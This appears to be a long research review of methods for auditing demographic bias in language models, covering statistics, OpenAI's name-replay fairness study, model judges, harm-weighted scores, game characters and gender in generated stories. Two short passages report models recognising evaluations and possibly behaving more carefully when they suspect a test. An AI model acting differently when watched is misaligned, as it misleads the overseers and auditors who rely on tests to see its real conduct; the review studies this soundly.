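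Then W+ = 5 + 4 + 3 = 12, W− = 2 + 1 = 3, and r = 9/15 = 0.6. r would be 1 if every difference favoured boys, −1 if every difference favoured girls, and 0 if W+ and W− were equal.

Five pairs are very little evidence, even with an r of 0.6. If a coin toss had decided the sign of each difference, r would be at least this far from zero 31% of the time. The value of r also doesn't show how much the tutoring differed, because it depends only on the signs and ranks of the differences. If every difference in the table were a hundredth of its size, r would still be 0.6.

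Pairs with no difference cause a further problem. Suppose the five pairs above came from a set of 100, and the other 95 were tied. An analyst who drops the ties would still report an r of 0.6. For their significance test, Zhao and colleagues use Pratt's method, which ranks the ties with the other pairs and then discards the ties' ranks. Calculating r the same way would give 0.21. Neither number shows that the tutor treated both groups identically in 95% of pairs, so a report should also give the average difference in the original units and the share of ties.

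### How many cases a test needs

Small gaps need large samples. Suppose a health tool makes errors for 15% of one group and 18% of another. A researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap (80% power), with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.15 × 0.85 + 0.18 × 0.82] / 0.03² ≈ 2,400

independent cases in each group. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The expression in square brackets measures how much individual outcomes vary, and the gap is squared underneath, so small gaps become expensive quickly. Telling 15% from 21% takes only about 640 cases per group.

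Matched prompts can considerably reduce the number of prompts needed to detect a gap in error rates, depending on how often only one version in a pair gets a wrong answer. If 9% of pairs are wrong only for the second group and 6% only for the first, detecting the three-point gap takes about 1,300 pairs. If those shares are 4% and 1%, about 430 pairs are enough.

However, the cases must be independent, and many audits produce large numbers of them by rewording a few originals. Tonneau and colleagues produced 4,440 health questions by combining 185 descriptions of symptoms with 24 ways of asking whether to seek care. In Wang and colleagues' legal question set, the questions where groups should be treated differently come from 66 scenarios, each phrased in around 15 ways. Rewordings of one scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so they add less information than new scenarios would. Wang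 and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole scenarios when they calculated their margins of error. In Miller's example of a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error (the typical error of the average) was three times larger after allowing for the grouping, so ignoring it would be equivalent to overstating the number of questions ninefold.

### Why average gaps are never zero

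Audits often summarise many comparisons by averaging the sizes of the gaps, ignoring which group each one favours. This makes a model look biased even if it treats everyone the same, because chance gaps in opposite directions no longer cancel out.

For the rank-biserial correlation, the average to expect from chance alone is roughly

average |r| ≈ 0.80 × √[2(2n + 1) / (3n(n + 1))],

where n is the number of pairs that differ. With 150 untied pairs and no true effect, it is about 0.075. With 50 it is 0.13, and with 15, the minimum that Zhao and colleagues allow, it is 0.23. Ties make matters worse because they leave fewer non-zero differences. Averaging over more measures doesn't help either, as the result only settles more firmly around the chance level.

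Zhao and colleagues treat an |r| of 0.10 as meaningful and report averages of |r| across several measures or demographic categories. They tested one model, GPT-5-mini, on only 150 physics and 150 chemistry questions, so an average of 0.10 for that model in those subjects is barely above what chance would produce, even if no pairs tied. Some of their other averages, such as 0.29 for the tone in which Qwen2.5-7B corrected mistakes in physics, are harder to attribute to chance unless very few pairs differed.

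Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove that sampling error inflates several common summaries of group differences. For example, the expected variance of scores across groups is the true variance plus the average sampling error of the groups' scores. Researchers can estimate that error and subtract it. Bootstrapping, the usual way of adding a margin of error, inflates the gap further because it repeatedly draws new samples from the data, and each draw adds noise. Lum and colleagues correct for both sources of noise. On a standard dataset of American incomes, the usual measures showed significant gaps in a model's performance between groups, but the corrected measure did not.

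A simpler check that works well for matched prompts is to swap the two group labels at random within each pair, recalculate the average |r|, and repeat this many times. The results show what averages to expect if the labels made no difference.

### Many comparisons and null results

An audit of several groups, tasks and models can involve dozens of tests. If 36 independent tests each have a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 84%. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction controls the expected share of false alarms among the findings. It uses each test's p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no true difference. The correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × k/36, where k is its place in the order. That result and all those before it count as findings.

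Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons and applied this correction. Job applicants with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with white names on a five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.092. This difference would count as significant on its own, but none of the 36 results was significant after correction. These tests measure how a model judges people, so they provide little evidence about how a tutor treats its pupils, but the same statistical methods apply.

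A null result is informative only if the test could have detected a gap. To check this, the two researchers planted artificial gaps in the emergency cases. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, and one of 0.10 as 0.08, which they could not distinguish from zero. After adding 12,000 entries to the hiring rankings, they could rule out a hiring penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid, but they could not rule out a penalty that large in lending or emergency care.

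Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reviewed 24 studies and counted 22 that found bias. They warn that this share may be inflated because studies that find no bias are published less often. The count also looks too high, since their table describes four of the studies as finding no significant bias or only minimal bias. Seven of the 24 studies dealt inadequately or unclearly with other factors that could explain a difference.

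### Whether the cue resembles real use

Even a statistically sound test may use a cue that few real users would give. A school database may supply the label "the student is Black", but pupils rarely state their race to a chatbot. When Tan and colleagues repeated their test with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily instead of labels, the effects were smaller, less consistent and often noisy. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found a similar pattern when models described themselves as members of a group. Models used stereotyped words in fewer descriptions when the prompt conveyed the group through a name or an interview format than when it stated a label.

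Tonneau and colleagues compared identity cues by testing three models on three kinds of advice, using 14.8 million prompts. They signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels, and gender through all of these except dialect. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, for both race and gender, at least two cues produced gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. An audit using a single cue would have found a different direction for the gap than the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

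The majority result may be wrong. Results for dialect differed from it most often on race, but many people use dialect when they write to a chatbot, while nobody types a label into memory by hand. Some reversals may also involve small gaps, since names and earlier conversations usually produced nearly equal results. The finding is still a serious problem for any audit that tests only names and claims to measure how a model treats Black users.

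One reason for the disagreement is that models recognise some cues far more readily than others. When Tonneau and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 and GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, both identified Black users about 99% of the time from a label, but less than 2% of the time from earlier conversations. Recognition can't fully explain the disagreement, though, because OLMo 2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, and its answers still changed more with dialect than those of the other two models. Dialect changes the wording of the request, and a model can respond to that without inferring race. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several realistic cues and reporting each separately.

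Models may also detect that a prompt is a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under different names, and the models ranked the applicants equally every time. When later asked what the request was for, the models described it, unprompted, as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. But they also ranked applicants equally when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the equal rankings do not prove that the models were hiding a preference.

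### Testing for differences that should exist

No statistic can determine whether a gap is unjustified. Yang and colleagues say their own method measures how sensitive a model is to a cue, not whether that sensitivity is appropriate. If a test includes only questions where the answers should match, a model that ignores everything about the user will get a perfect score.

The question sets by Wang and colleagues include questions that require distinguishing between groups. In one legal question, a shop bans headwear at work, and the model must choose which item the shop could refuse to let a job applicant wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The correct answer is the cap, because US employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice, so a model that treats the two items alike is wrong.

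One review of benchmarks calls tests of facts descriptive and tests of values normative. A third kind, the correlation test, looks for associations, such as the jobs a model gives to men and women in stories, without specifying whether the text should reflect the world as it is or as it ought to be. More than half of the benchmarks reviewed were correlation tests, and so are most comparisons of typical words. Such a comparison can show that feedback to one group contains more praise, but someone who knows about teaching has to judge whether the praise is a problem.

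The objection is that people dispute the "right" answer to a normative question. One of the sets has questions about whether more effort should go into raising the representation of Black or white Americans in an occupation, and "no additional effort" counts as wrong when Black Americans are underrepresented. Opponents of affirmative action would disagree. Wang and colleagues accept that people may reject the values behind a set, and advise users to choose those that fit their purpose instead of averaging across sets.

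Models with low scores may still be able to recognise relevant differences. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models often can, but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier answer. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, decide whether a question called for a distinction before answering it. Each model was tested on four normative sets, and in 28 of the 40 pairings this method gave the highest difference awareness of the five compared.

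That fits their explanation, but a model can also raise this score by singling out groups more often, including when it shouldn't. When Wang and colleagues wrote prompts to encourage difference awareness, models recognised more of the real differences but also drew more distinctions where none belonged. Zhang and colleagues found that correcting a model's first decision did not always improve its final answer, and sometimes made it worse.

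An audit of a personalised product can use the same two-sided design. For a health tool, one prompt in each pair might mention a pregnancy. Half the pairs would ask about medicines for which pregnancy changes the safe answer, and half would ask about things it doesn't affect, such as a splinter or a lost prescription. A doctor would have to sort the questions before the test. The two halves would need separate scores, because a tool that fails to adjust its answers for pregnancy and one that adjusts them unnecessarily could otherwise get the same average.

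## Measuring skew in real conversations and realistic tasks

In most of the tests described so far, researchers wrote the requests themselves. Eloundou and colleagues instead took about 1.1 million real ChatGPT requests from OpenAI's data and replayed them under different user names.

### Replaying real requests

The team started with English requests that paying users sent between late 2023 and 9 January 2024, from which software had removed personal details. They used a sample of 10,000 to list nine domains, such as employment, education, health and entertainment, and 66 tasks within them, such as "write a story" and "debug code". GPT-4o then sorted another 11.4 million requests, of which about 30% fitted one of the tasks. The team kept up to 20,000 requests per task, plus a random sample of 100,000 from all chats.

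The researchers used only the first message of each conversation, because a different first answer might have led the user to write a different second message. For each request, they generated answers for two randomly chosen names from each group, which gives four comparisons between any two groups. The groups were women and men, and Asian, Black, Hispanic and white users. They tested six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, though many of the detailed results are for GPT-4o-mini.

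The model received the name either as a saved memory or in a profile written by the user. GPT-4o-mini's rates of harmful stereotypes were about twice as high with memory as with a profile. This may be partly because OpenAI instructed the model to acknowledge the profile only when a request directly related to it.

### The harmful-stereotype score

The model judge, GPT-4o, received a request and two answers, without the names. It chose whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would. It judged each pair in both orders, because a judge may favour whichever answer comes first.

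A pair is "forward" if the stereotype matches the names that actually produced the answers, and "reverse" if it runs the other way. The score for a request x is

h(x) = P(forward) − P(reverse),

and the overall score is the average of h(x) across requests.

The subtraction removes stereotypes that arise by chance. Suppose ChatGPT answers the request for "ECE" projects with education half the time and engineering half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs the woman gets education and the man gets engineering, and in another quarter the reverse happens, so the score is zero. If women get education 60% of the time and men 40%, the forward rate is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, the reverse rate is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the score is 0.20, which equals the gap between 60% and 40%. In the real data, reverse ratings were only about a tenth as common as forward ones, so chance accounts for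 little of what the judge found.

Like any comparison between users, the score misses stereotypes that everyone receives.

### What the study found

In random chats, the score for harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1%, or one pair in 1,000, for every model. It was highest for open-ended tasks, especially "write a story", where GPT-3.5 Turbo scored over 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. Unlike a request to fix a line of code, a story lets the model choose a character's sex, job and temperament. Scores for race were generally lower than those for gender, except in travel, where a model might recommend an Asian restaurant to a user with an Asian name.

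OpenAI's summary of the study, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), also states that less than 1% of name-based differences reflected a harmful stereotype. That figure has a different denominator, which excludes requests for which the name made no difference.

The judge also rated GPT-4o-mini's answers on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the team found no significant difference by gender or race. Similarly, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found only a tiny gap in GPT-4's accuracy between male and female names. These results are good evidence that names alone had little effect on the quality of these models' answers. They are weaker evidence about users who mention poor schooling or write in broken English, for whom other studies found larger losses. A judge can also miss a factual error that it would have made itself.

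### Why a small rate can matter

Eloundou and colleagues report that ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. That would be 15 million of every 100 million chats, and at a rate of 0.1%, a harmful stereotype would skew about 15,000 answers. A person with a stored name who makes ten requests a day would get three or four such answers a year. That person would be unlikely to notice a pattern from so few cases, especially as users don't see the answers that other people get. OpenAI gives this as a reason to measure rare patterns that could do harm in aggregate.

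The total doesn't show how much harm each case does. A story with a female nurse is minor, and many users would not object to it, but career advice that steers a woman away from engineering could do her serious harm. The average also doesn't show how the cases are distributed across tasks. A children's story app built on GPT-3.5 Turbo would have had a rate more than twenty times the overall one.

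Names are also only part of the information a system has about its users. Replaying a request under another name keeps the wording and topic the same, so the study could not detect whether responses vary with dialect, fluency or subject matter. It also left out age, income, disability and languages other than English, and it included no non-binary users. The 0.1% measures only name-based gender stereotypes, and the total skew users experience could be considerably larger.

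### How far to trust a model judge

Researchers validate a model judge by having people rate a sample of the same answers. Eloundou and colleagues selected 50 pairs of answers to public requests, spread across the range of the judge's scores, and gave crowd workers nearly the same instructions as the judge. For race, half the raters came from each of the two groups compared. The table shows the correlation between the average human rating and the ratings of three possible judges, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

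| Groups compared | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Asian and white | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Black and white | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.34 |

GPT-4o judges gender stereotypes reasonably well but stereotypes about Hispanic users poorly. The low scores for race could therefore mean that there is less bias or that GPT-4o misses more of it. The team concluded that models from other companies agreed with people no better, but Llama 3.1 405B did much better on the Hispanic comparison. With so few pairs, some of that advantage may be due to chance. Choosing pairs from the whole range of scores also tends to raise correlations, because clear cases are easier to agree on than the near-identical answers that make up most real traffic.

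In an early version, the judge's instructions stated which answer had gone to which group. GPT-4o then labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after the team swapped the labels. Hiding the groups reduced this problem. It also means that false alarms should fall about equally in both directions and cancel out in the score. However, a judge that missed half of the stereotypes would still halve the measured rate.

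Hiding the groups can't help if the judge has the same skew it is scoring. A judge that treats nursing as ordinary advice for a woman and medicine as ordinary advice for a man will choose "neither". The risk is greater when the judge and the tested model come from the same developer, as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini do. Llama and Claude agreed with people about equally well on gender, which is some reassurance, but all of these models learned from similar text. The human raters may have missed the same stereotypes.

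AI judges are less reliable on subtler differences. The team also used GPT-4o to look for recurring contrasts between groups. It suggested possible features from seven requests at a time, then checked each feature across thousands of pairs of answers. Answers to women used simpler language in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. But GPT-4o's simplicity ratings had a correlation of only 0.48 with people's. For one grammar question, it rated one answer as simpler with 100% certainty, while 55% of human ratings favoured the other. The team treats these contrasts as a proof of concept.

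### Later results from OpenAI

OpenAI now uses the method as one of its standard tests and reports the results in its system cards, the documents it publishes about a model's safety. The test has changed since 2024. The user opens with "Hi, I'm Ashley" or "Hi, I'm Brian", the model replies with a greeting, and the user then makes one of over 600 requests, such as "Write a fairytale". OpenAI chose requests on which GPT-4o-mini had shown high rates of bias. It considers them about ten times harder than normal requests, so it divides the result by ten.

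OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 (2026) gives scores for the reasoning versions of its models, with 0.0128 for GPT-5.1, 0.0100 for GPT-5.2, 0.0088 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0112 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers the faster versions, with 0.0093 for GPT-5.2, 0.0072 for GPT-5.3 and 0.0101 for GPT-5.5. The faster models' confidence intervals overlap, and the reasoning version of GPT-5.5 was on a par with its predecessors, so these releases show no clear sign of progress or decline.

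A score of 0.01, or 1%, is ten times the 2024 rate, but this doesn't show that bias has increased tenfold, because the requests are different, the name appears in the conversation itself, and dividing by ten is only a rough adjustment. The scores are more useful for comparing models. Even then, requests chosen for one old model's weaknesses may not reveal new weaknesses.

In the card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI still uses GPT-4o as the judge and cites its agreement with human ratings. Keeping the same judge makes scores easier to compare over time, but the published check of that agreement used answers from models from 2024 or earlier. A new human check on answers from current models would make the newer scores more convincing.

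### Short stereotype tests and realistic tasks

Few researchers have access to millions of private chats, so many use short tests instead. In BBQ, one of the best known, a model must answer questions such as whether a girl or a boy is better at maths when the text gives too little information to tell. Google and Anthropic both reported BBQ results for models released in 2023. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, call such tests "trick tests" because they are contrived to provoke bias and few users would ask such questions.

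Researchers tested whether short tests predict bias in realistic writing, using seven Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM models and 40 occupations. One short test asks who "she" is in a sentence about a physician and a secretary. Another gives the model "accountant is" and measures how likely the next word is to be male or female. The realistic tasks were writing bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do a given job, profiles of imaginary users for product designers, and reading exercises for learners of English. Each model wrote 30 or 64 texts per task and occupation, and the team counted male and female pronouns to decide the gender of the person each text was about.

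They calculated three scores, where m and f are the shares of texts about men and women in an occupation, and s and a are the shares that fit and contradict the stereotype:

neutrality = average of |m − f|

skew = average of (m − f)

stereotype = average of (s − a)

The scores measure different problems. Half of the occupations employ mostly men and half mostly women. If a model always matched a character's gender to the majority in their occupation, making every plumber a man and every nurse a woman, it would score 1 on neutrality, 0 on skew and 1 on stereotype. If it wrote only about men, it would score 1 on neutrality, 1 on skew and 0 on stereotype.

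Among the three Llama 2 models, the middle-sized one was the least biased on all three scores in the short tests. In the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected by chance. The Flan-PaLM results were similar. Results also varied widely between the realistic tasks, so a model that does well on bedtime stories may do badly on language exercises.

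With only three or four models in each family, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. It covers one kind of bias, and Lum and colleagues wrote the realistic prompts themselves instead of collecting them from users. But earlier comparisons of internal measures with bias in applications also mostly found little connection. Short tests are useful for studying what a model has learned, but they are a poor basis for choosing the model behind a tutor or a story app. OpenAI's rates also may not carry over to a product with a different task and system prompt.

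### Weighting results by possible harm

A biased decision about surgery can do more damage than a biased news summary. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, build this into a single score. They sort nine applications into three tiers:

- severe harm, with a weight of 3: medical decisions, legal judgments, recruitment and mental health
- moderate harm, with a weight of 2: education, recommendations and translation
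- mild harm, with a weight of 1: news summaries and general chatbots

Each of twelve datasets gives a fairness score s between 0 and 1, where higher is better, and the HALF score is

HALF = 100 × (sum of w × s) / (sum of w),

where w is the dataset's weight. The six severe datasets carry 18 of the 27 points of weight, and the only education dataset carries 2.

The paper claims that weighting substantially changes the ranking of models, but its "unweighted" scores do not match the plain averages of the dataset scores it lists, as the table shows for five of the eight models.

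| Model | HALF score | "Unweighted" score in the paper | Plain average of the 12 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.7 | 76.3 | 60.9 |
| o4-mini | 58.5 | 54.6 | 55.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.9 | 54.6 | 56.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.1 | 56.8 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.6 | 60.3 | 48.6 |

Weighting the scores by harm changes the ranking in only two places. o4-mini swaps with GPT-4.1-mini, and two small Llama models swap lower down. GPT-4.1 was already fifth on the unweighted averages, although according to the paper it drops from second place when harm is counted.

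The individual scores are more informative. o4-mini scored 0.76 on both medical datasets and 0.25 on education, which supports Lum and colleagues' view that each use needs its own test. Scores can differ even within one application, as GPT-4.1 scored 0.10 on one mental health dataset and 0.65 on the other. For general chatbots, Mekky and colleagues rely partly on BBQ, so part of that score comes from a short stereotype test.

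Ranking uses by possible harm is a sensible way to decide what to test first. But in a weighted average, good translation can offset dangerous medical advice, and a clinic needs to know only about the medical advice. The weights are also a matter of judgement, as Mekky and colleagues acknowledge when they note, for example, that translation in a medical setting would belong in the severe tier.

### The age of the models tested

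Most published audits, including OpenAI's 2024 study, cover models that their developers have since replaced. Lum and colleagues used Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM, both from 2023 or earlier, and the newest models in HALF are from spring 2025. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* in September 2026, several generations later.

Old rates and rankings are therefore weak evidence about current products, and there is no simple way to adjust them. Scores for "write a story" fell by more than half from GPT-3.5 Turbo to its successors, but OpenAI's newer test shows no clear trend from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. Old audits still show that a certain cue can change a certain kind of text, which helps later auditors decide what to test. They may also apply directly to products that still run on older models.

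Newer models may be harder to test even with real requests. When OpenAI replayed about 54,000 of its staff's past coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which came from a mix of models. A model that suspects a test might also write more carefully about gender or race than it would for a real user, though these replays did not test fairness.

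## Game characters and generated stories

A language model in a game can affect players through the decisions its characters make and through the people and plots it writes. If a model-run shopkeeper charges elves more than dwarves, the game is harder for players who chose an elf. If the model makes every blacksmith a man, the game is no harder for anyone, but every player sees the same stereotype.

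Human writers have produced similar skews for decades. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Considerations of Large Language Models in Game Playing*, cite a count of dialogue in 50 role-playing games, where male characters spoke nearly twice as much as female characters. Early research on language models in games paid little attention to the problem. Sweetser (2024), in *Large Language Models and Video Games*, sorted 76 papers into four themes, none of which was bias.

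### Trading, sharing and competing

*FAIRGAMER* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that the team has since revised, tests the decisions a model makes when it plays a game character, such as a barbarian, and deals with others, such as a bard. When trading, the model sets a customer's discount, from 0% to 100%. When sharing, it divides 100 action points among the other members of a team it captains. When competing, it meets a rival for limited resources and can cooperate, raid or stay neutral.

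Shi and colleagues ran 2,088 prompts ten times each on seven models. The prompts vary the characters' class (in games, an occupation such as wizard), race, age or nationality. Some of the groups are real, such as journalists, Asian people or Egyptians, and others come from games such as Baldur's Gate 3 and Stellaris. The prompts don't mention a character's needs, skill or wealth, so the team counts any variation between groups as bias.

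They summarise the variation in a score called FairMCV:

FairMCV = 1 / (1 + log(1 + spread / mean size)).

For discounts, the spread is the standard deviation of the average discounts that different characters receive, and the mean size is the overall average. Suppose three groups get average discounts of 8%, 10% and 12%. The sample standard deviation is 2 percentage points and the mean is 10%, so the ratio is 0.2. Adding 1 to the ratio and taking the natural logarithm gives about 0.18. Adding 1 again and taking the reciprocal gives a score of about 0.85. A model that gave everyone the same discount would score 1.

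The paper reports these scores as percentages and treats anything above 95% as fair, which allows a spread of about 5% of the mean. The table averages each model's scores over the four traits.

| Model | Trading | Sharing | Competing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.4 | 88.0 | 76.4 | 85.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 94.4 | 88.6 | 73.2 | 85.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.6 | 89.0 | 72.1 | 84.9 |
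| Grok-4 | 76.1 | 89.7 | 73.7 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.8 | 89.5 | 68.4 | 78.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.2 | 86.3 | 66.3 | 77.9 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 76.6 | 87.2 | 67.0 | 76.9 |

Most of the difference between models comes from trading. All seven share points about equally evenly, and all seven score lowest when competing.

### How far to trust the scores

Shi and colleagues conclude that competition amplifies bias, but chance could explain part of this result. In the competing task, the decision consists of the shares of the ten runs in which the model cooperated, raided or stayed neutral. A model that ignored its rival's identity and picked one of the three options at random each time would still score about 73%, because the shares vary by chance with only ten runs per pairing. Four of the seven models scored about that or higher.

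The other three scored clearly lower, so chance alone is unlikely to explain their results. DeepSeek-V3.2 also scored slightly lower at temperature zero, which removes the randomness but can exaggerate small preferences. The team offers a proof that scores are comparable between tasks with one number and tasks with three, but the proof assumes that the numbers vary independently, which is impossible for three shares that must add up to 100%.

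The score also depends on how one describes a decision. Discounts of 8%, 10% and 12% on a 100-coin sword mean prices of 92, 90 and 88 coins. The formula gives 0.85 for the discounts and 0.98, which counts as fair, for the prices.

The paper is inconsistent about model size. According to the abstract, larger models are more biased, but according to the results section, bias comes mainly from training data and post-training rather than size. The scores don't support the abstract's claim. Llama 3.1 8B beat Llama 3.3 70B by one point, and both averaged 83.2% on Chinese prompts. DeepSeek-V3.2 is far larger and scored lower, but it was also trained differently, so its score doesn't show the effect of size alone.

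It is also debatable how much of the variation is bias. The averages mix real demographic groups with invented groups such as wizards and warriors. A shopkeeper who gives a warrior a better price on a sword than a wizard may simply be good role-play, and players may even enjoy a dwarf who distrusts elves. Giving Black customers worse prices than white ones would be much harder to defend. FairMCV also doesn't show which group is worse off. Discounts of 8%, 10% and 12% get the same score whichever group receives the 8%, so a studio would need to check the prices themselves.

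### Votes and targets in Werewolf

Zhang and colleagues used the party game Werewolf to study who gets attacked. Two of the seven players are secretly werewolves. Each night the werewolves choose someone to kill, a guard protects one player, and a seer learns one player's role. During the day the survivors talk, judge how far to trust one another, and vote on whom to eliminate. The Chinese model GLM-3 played all seven parts in 96 games.

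When the genders of the other players were swapped, GLM-3 protected the same player in only 35% of cases as a guard and checked the same player in 64% as a seer. As a werewolf, it kept the same vote about 37% of the time.

Much of this change could be ordinary randomness, because the paper reports no repeat runs with unchanged prompts. On the first night a guard knows almost nothing about the other players, and a guard who picked one of the seven at random would repeat the choice only 14% of the time.

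The gender of the players chosen is better evidence. Werewolves attacked women more often, and guards protected men more often. In one game, GLM-3, playing the guard, chose to protect a player it described as the only other man. But more women than men survived among werewolves, guards and seers, so the attacks did not put women at a general disadvantage.

The survival result is uncertain. Each game had one seer, so the experiment had 48 seers of each gender, and a survival gap of less than about 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

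In another 70 games, the team replaced the gender labels with first names such as Scott and Judith. More than half of the votes changed when a player's own name appeared in its prompt, but this compares having a name with having none, so it doesn't isolate the effect of gender. The team also singles out some names as unlucky in certain roles, such as Kenneth as the guard, but with seven names assigned at random, each would have been the guard in only about ten games.

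### What real users make of skewed characters

Neither experiment involved human players, and there appears to be no published study of how demographic skew in model-driven characters affects players. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 130 people play a game with either scripted or model-driven characters. The model-driven ones took more mental effort, partly because players had to put their own thoughts into words. The study did not measure skew, but typing freely, unlike picking lines from a menu, also reveals a player's spelling and dialect.

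The closest evidence comes from AI companions, chatbots that people talk to as friends or partners. In 2025 Meta shut down a set of AI profiles after complaints about characters such as Liv, a Black mother whose talk of collard greens and fried chicken struck critics as a caricature. In *Stereotypically Yours*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models produce such stereotypes when the prompt gives a character's race but no personality. They gave three small models a race, gender, age and income to adopt, then had them fill in standard questionnaires about aggression (scored from 29 to 145) and submissiveness (16 to 80).

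Ministral 14B scored Black men 21 points higher on aggression than otherwise identical white men, Hispanic men 25 points higher and Indigenous men 33 points higher. For Qwen 3.5 9B these gaps were 8 to 10 points, and GPT-5-nano showed no reliable difference. All three models made Asian men more submissive than white men, by 5 to 12 points. All three, including GPT-5-nano, also made poorer characters more aggressive and more submissive. These scores come from questionnaire answers, which may differ from how a character talks, but they show that a race label alone can change a character's personality.

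The team then interviewed 12 American users of AI companions, who chatted with two versions of a character. One version was instructed to bring up its race naturally and the other to claim no race, and the users did not know which was which. Some disliked overt references to race but still expected culturally distinctive answers, and they disagreed about which portrayals were stereotypes. Twelve people are too few to show how common each view is, but a game designer who simply added or removed racial cues would probably disappoint some players.

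### Women at work in generated stories

Stories by early language models followed traditional gender roles. *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference* (2021) found that both human-written stories and GPT-2's focused more on appearance when describing female protagonists than male ones, and that the gap was wider in GPT-2's. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) recount in *Neutrality Bites* that Lucy and Bamman found a similar pattern in GPT-3, whose stories described women mainly by their looks and associated men with power.

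Later models write about far more women. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models to write the opening of a story about someone in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation, and inferred the main character's gender from the name. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men in only 5. Even lawyers were mostly women, although the profession is fairly balanced. By contrast, men made up 82% of the protagonists in stories by GPT-2 XL, an older model with little of the post-training that is now standard. Finkley and colleagues cite Spillner, who found a similar reversal in ChatGPT's stories, with too many women in some male-dominated jobs as well as in female-dominated ones.

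The stereotypes remained in the ranking of jobs. A model can add women to every occupation and still put the most women in the jobs that people think of as female. Chen and colleagues ranked the occupations by the share of men each model gave them, then compared each ranking with people's ratings of how masculine each job seems and with American employment figures. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. All ten models agreed better with the ratings than with the employment figures. GPT-4o mini, for example, scored 0.67 against the ratings and 0.59 against the employment figures. Some of this gap may come from the data, because the employment figures often combine jobs that people rated separately, such as writer and author. But the agreement with the ratings is strong in most of the models.

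Chen and colleagues suspect that post-training caused the shift towards women. That is plausible, though GPT-2 XL also differs from newer models in size and training data. OpenAI compared its models before and after reinforcement learning, which provides better evidence that post-training can change gender stereotypes, but it did not count characters.

### Talking animals

If developers have corrected for gender in stories about human jobs, the correction may not carry over to other kinds of story. Finkley and colleagues tested this with talking animals, which are common in children's books and tend to be made male by human writers. They gave six models an unfinished line, such as "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving," and asked for up to three more sentences. They used seven animals and four settings, ran each model at two or three temperatures, and collected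 23,800 stories.

The team checked their software against 200 stories they had labelled by hand, then used it to find the pronouns that referred to the animal. They counted a character as neutral if the story called it "it" or "they", or only repeated "the bear". For comparison, they had 1,327 people's answers to a nearly identical prompt. The online magazine *The Pudding* had recruited these people for an earlier study. The last column of the table gives the female share of the characters that were not neutral.

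| Writer | Neutral (%) | Male (%) | Female (%) | Female share of gendered characters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3 | 11.5 | 3.2 | 22 |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9 | 27.9 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 40.2 | 2.8 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6 | 62.7 | 1.7 | 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0 | 65.2 | 1.8 | 3 |
| People | 46.7 | 39.8 | 13.4 | 25 |

Only 513 of the 23,800 animals were female, and more than half of those were cats. Of 3,400 stories about bears, 8 had a female bear. Temperament made little difference. According to the University of Washington's (2026) account of the study, the models used "they" for a single animal in only two stories, compared with about 3% of people's answers.

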